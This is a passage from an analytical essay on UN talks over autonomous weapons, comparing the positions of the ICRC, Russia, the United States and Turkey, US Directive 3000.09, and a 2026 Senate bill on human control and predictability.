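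Delegations spent some of that time choosing a verb. Some refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times reports the word as "elaborate". The wording matters to governments that don't want to concede in advance that the result will be a treaty.

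The mandate's subject may matter as much. According to Anews, the instrument will address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, alongside "other possible measures". A state that opposes new prohibitions could argue that the group's job is to explain the existing rules, and its opponents could point to the other measures in response. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, expected the talks to clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which states can regulate.

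Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open". Both descriptions seem accurate. Before September, the group had never agreed on substantive elements for an instrument, and now it has both the elements and a task. But the states that opposed a binding text in November can all do so again in 2028.

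Supporters of a treaty cite several totals, which measure different things. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations after the expert group's work, 70 of them CCW members, or about 55% of the membership. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty in November. All three totals show wide support, but that doesn't help much in the CCW, where one objection can block a decision. The General Assembly votes by majority, so campaigners see it as another place to start negotiations, but the states with the most advanced weapons might stay away.

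### Positions and reasons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not risk breaking the law, since their sensors would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would use these weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

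For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants states to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It says an earlier draft included this limit but the July draft dropped it. The limit would not affect the radar-hunting munition, but it would bar a drone that hunts "military vehicles" from targeting requisitioned lorries.

The ICRC's case is partly ethical. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ban even perfectly predictable weapons if they target people. An objection based only on unpredictability would no longer apply once tests showed that the weapons were predictable enough.

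*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, supports similar bans. He wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as weapons that target people. Campaigners at Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots say the weapons are spreading faster than the talks are moving. They blame the consensus rule, which they say a few states use to block progress.

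Russia argues that existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. He expected the weapons to reduce harm in war. He also said human control is important for complying with the law, but each state should decide its form.

The last point is the weakest part of the Russian position. If existing law already requires foresight and control, states could write down what that means without adding any new duty. A state free to choose its own form of control could also choose one that provides almost no control. The argument against banning a technology before knowing whether it kills more or fewer civilians is stronger, though Russia has offered little public evidence that it will kill fewer.

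The United States gave more technical reasons in September. Its delegate wanted the text to state legal rules correctly and to mark anything that was not a legal rule. He also noted that states belong to different treaties. These concerns could explain hostility to the word "predictability", which even Britain said had no distinct legal meaning. But he did not mention the word in that statement. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the report, but does not attribute particular deletions to either. The Los Angeles Times describes both as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

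Turkey set out its conditions in the most detail. Its delegate said that where the report uses "must", it only restates duties a state already has, and that Turkey is not bound by the Protocol. Turkey also did not accept that the rules were settled customary law. This affects the first premise of the legal argument, because a state that is outside the Protocol and doubts that its rules are customary law can dispute how far the ban on unpredictable effects binds it.

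Turkey added that "control" does not mean constant direct control of a weapon at every phase, and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. This position fits most of the theories of control described earlier, provided the person knew what those parameters would lead to. Turkey also wanted to protect its arms industry, so it asked that nobody read the report as limiting legitimate research or as requiring states to share source code or training data. It opposed using the report as a step towards a treaty.

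### The American directive

The United States has had a policy on these weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, from 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area and targets beforehand.

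The directive supports that judgement with the testing duties described earlier. The tests must show that the weapon works as anticipated, so they are in effect a predictability requirement, though one that sets no maximum failure rate.

Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. Their checks include whether the design limits the weapon's area, time and targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

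Designers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines failure broadly, so this duty covers much more than broken parts, including enemy interference, which the 2012 version called "loss of control". But "minimise" is vague. A programme manager can minimise failures as far as the budget and schedule allow and still field a weapon that fails often.

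The directive binds the department, but the department's leaders can revise or withdraw it without asking Congress. Civilians harmed by a weapon can't sue under it.

### The bill in the Senate

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 8 June 2026 that would turn much of the directive into law and make it stricter. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require the department, before developing a weapon, to plan tests that establish its reliability and "predictability of effects". The weapon would have to record its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions. Department staff with the right clearance would have to be able to audit its technology and, as far as possible, explain it. The bill would therefore put into American law some version of all four qualities that disappeared from the UN report.

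It would also give a better answer than the UN drafts did on when to repeat a review. A modified weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment differed materially from those already approved, or if the army expected different enemy countermeasures. The department would have to monitor changes in both the software and the surroundings. The exemption for supervised base and ship defences would no longer apply where the engagement zone included densely populated areas.

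The bill is less convincing on who must have foresight. For each engagement or class of engagements, it would make a "designated commander" accountable and give that person "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". This would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. The rule prevents generals from blaming a lieutenant, but a general who commands thousands of munitions probably knows much less about the square being searched than the lieutenant does.

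The bill's scope is also uneven, because its main design rules cover only weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. They might not cover a munition that matches radar signals by fixed rules, even though it could kill the same people. Excluding such weapons may be reasonable because they are easier to predict, but a badly written fixed rule can also do a great deal of harm. Like the directive, the bill sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for weapons "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", so officials would still decide what is sufficient.

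The provision on lost communications is the hardest to interpret. The 2012 version of the directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The bill would extend this rule to autonomous weapons. After losing communications, they could not select and engage individual targets, or groups, classes or types of target, that an authorised operator had not already selected.

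The radar-hunting munition may go on searching for its two models of radar without a link if the operator only has to select the type of target. If she has to select the individual radar, the munition must stop searching as soon as the enemy jams the link, so an army facing heavy jamming could hardly use it.
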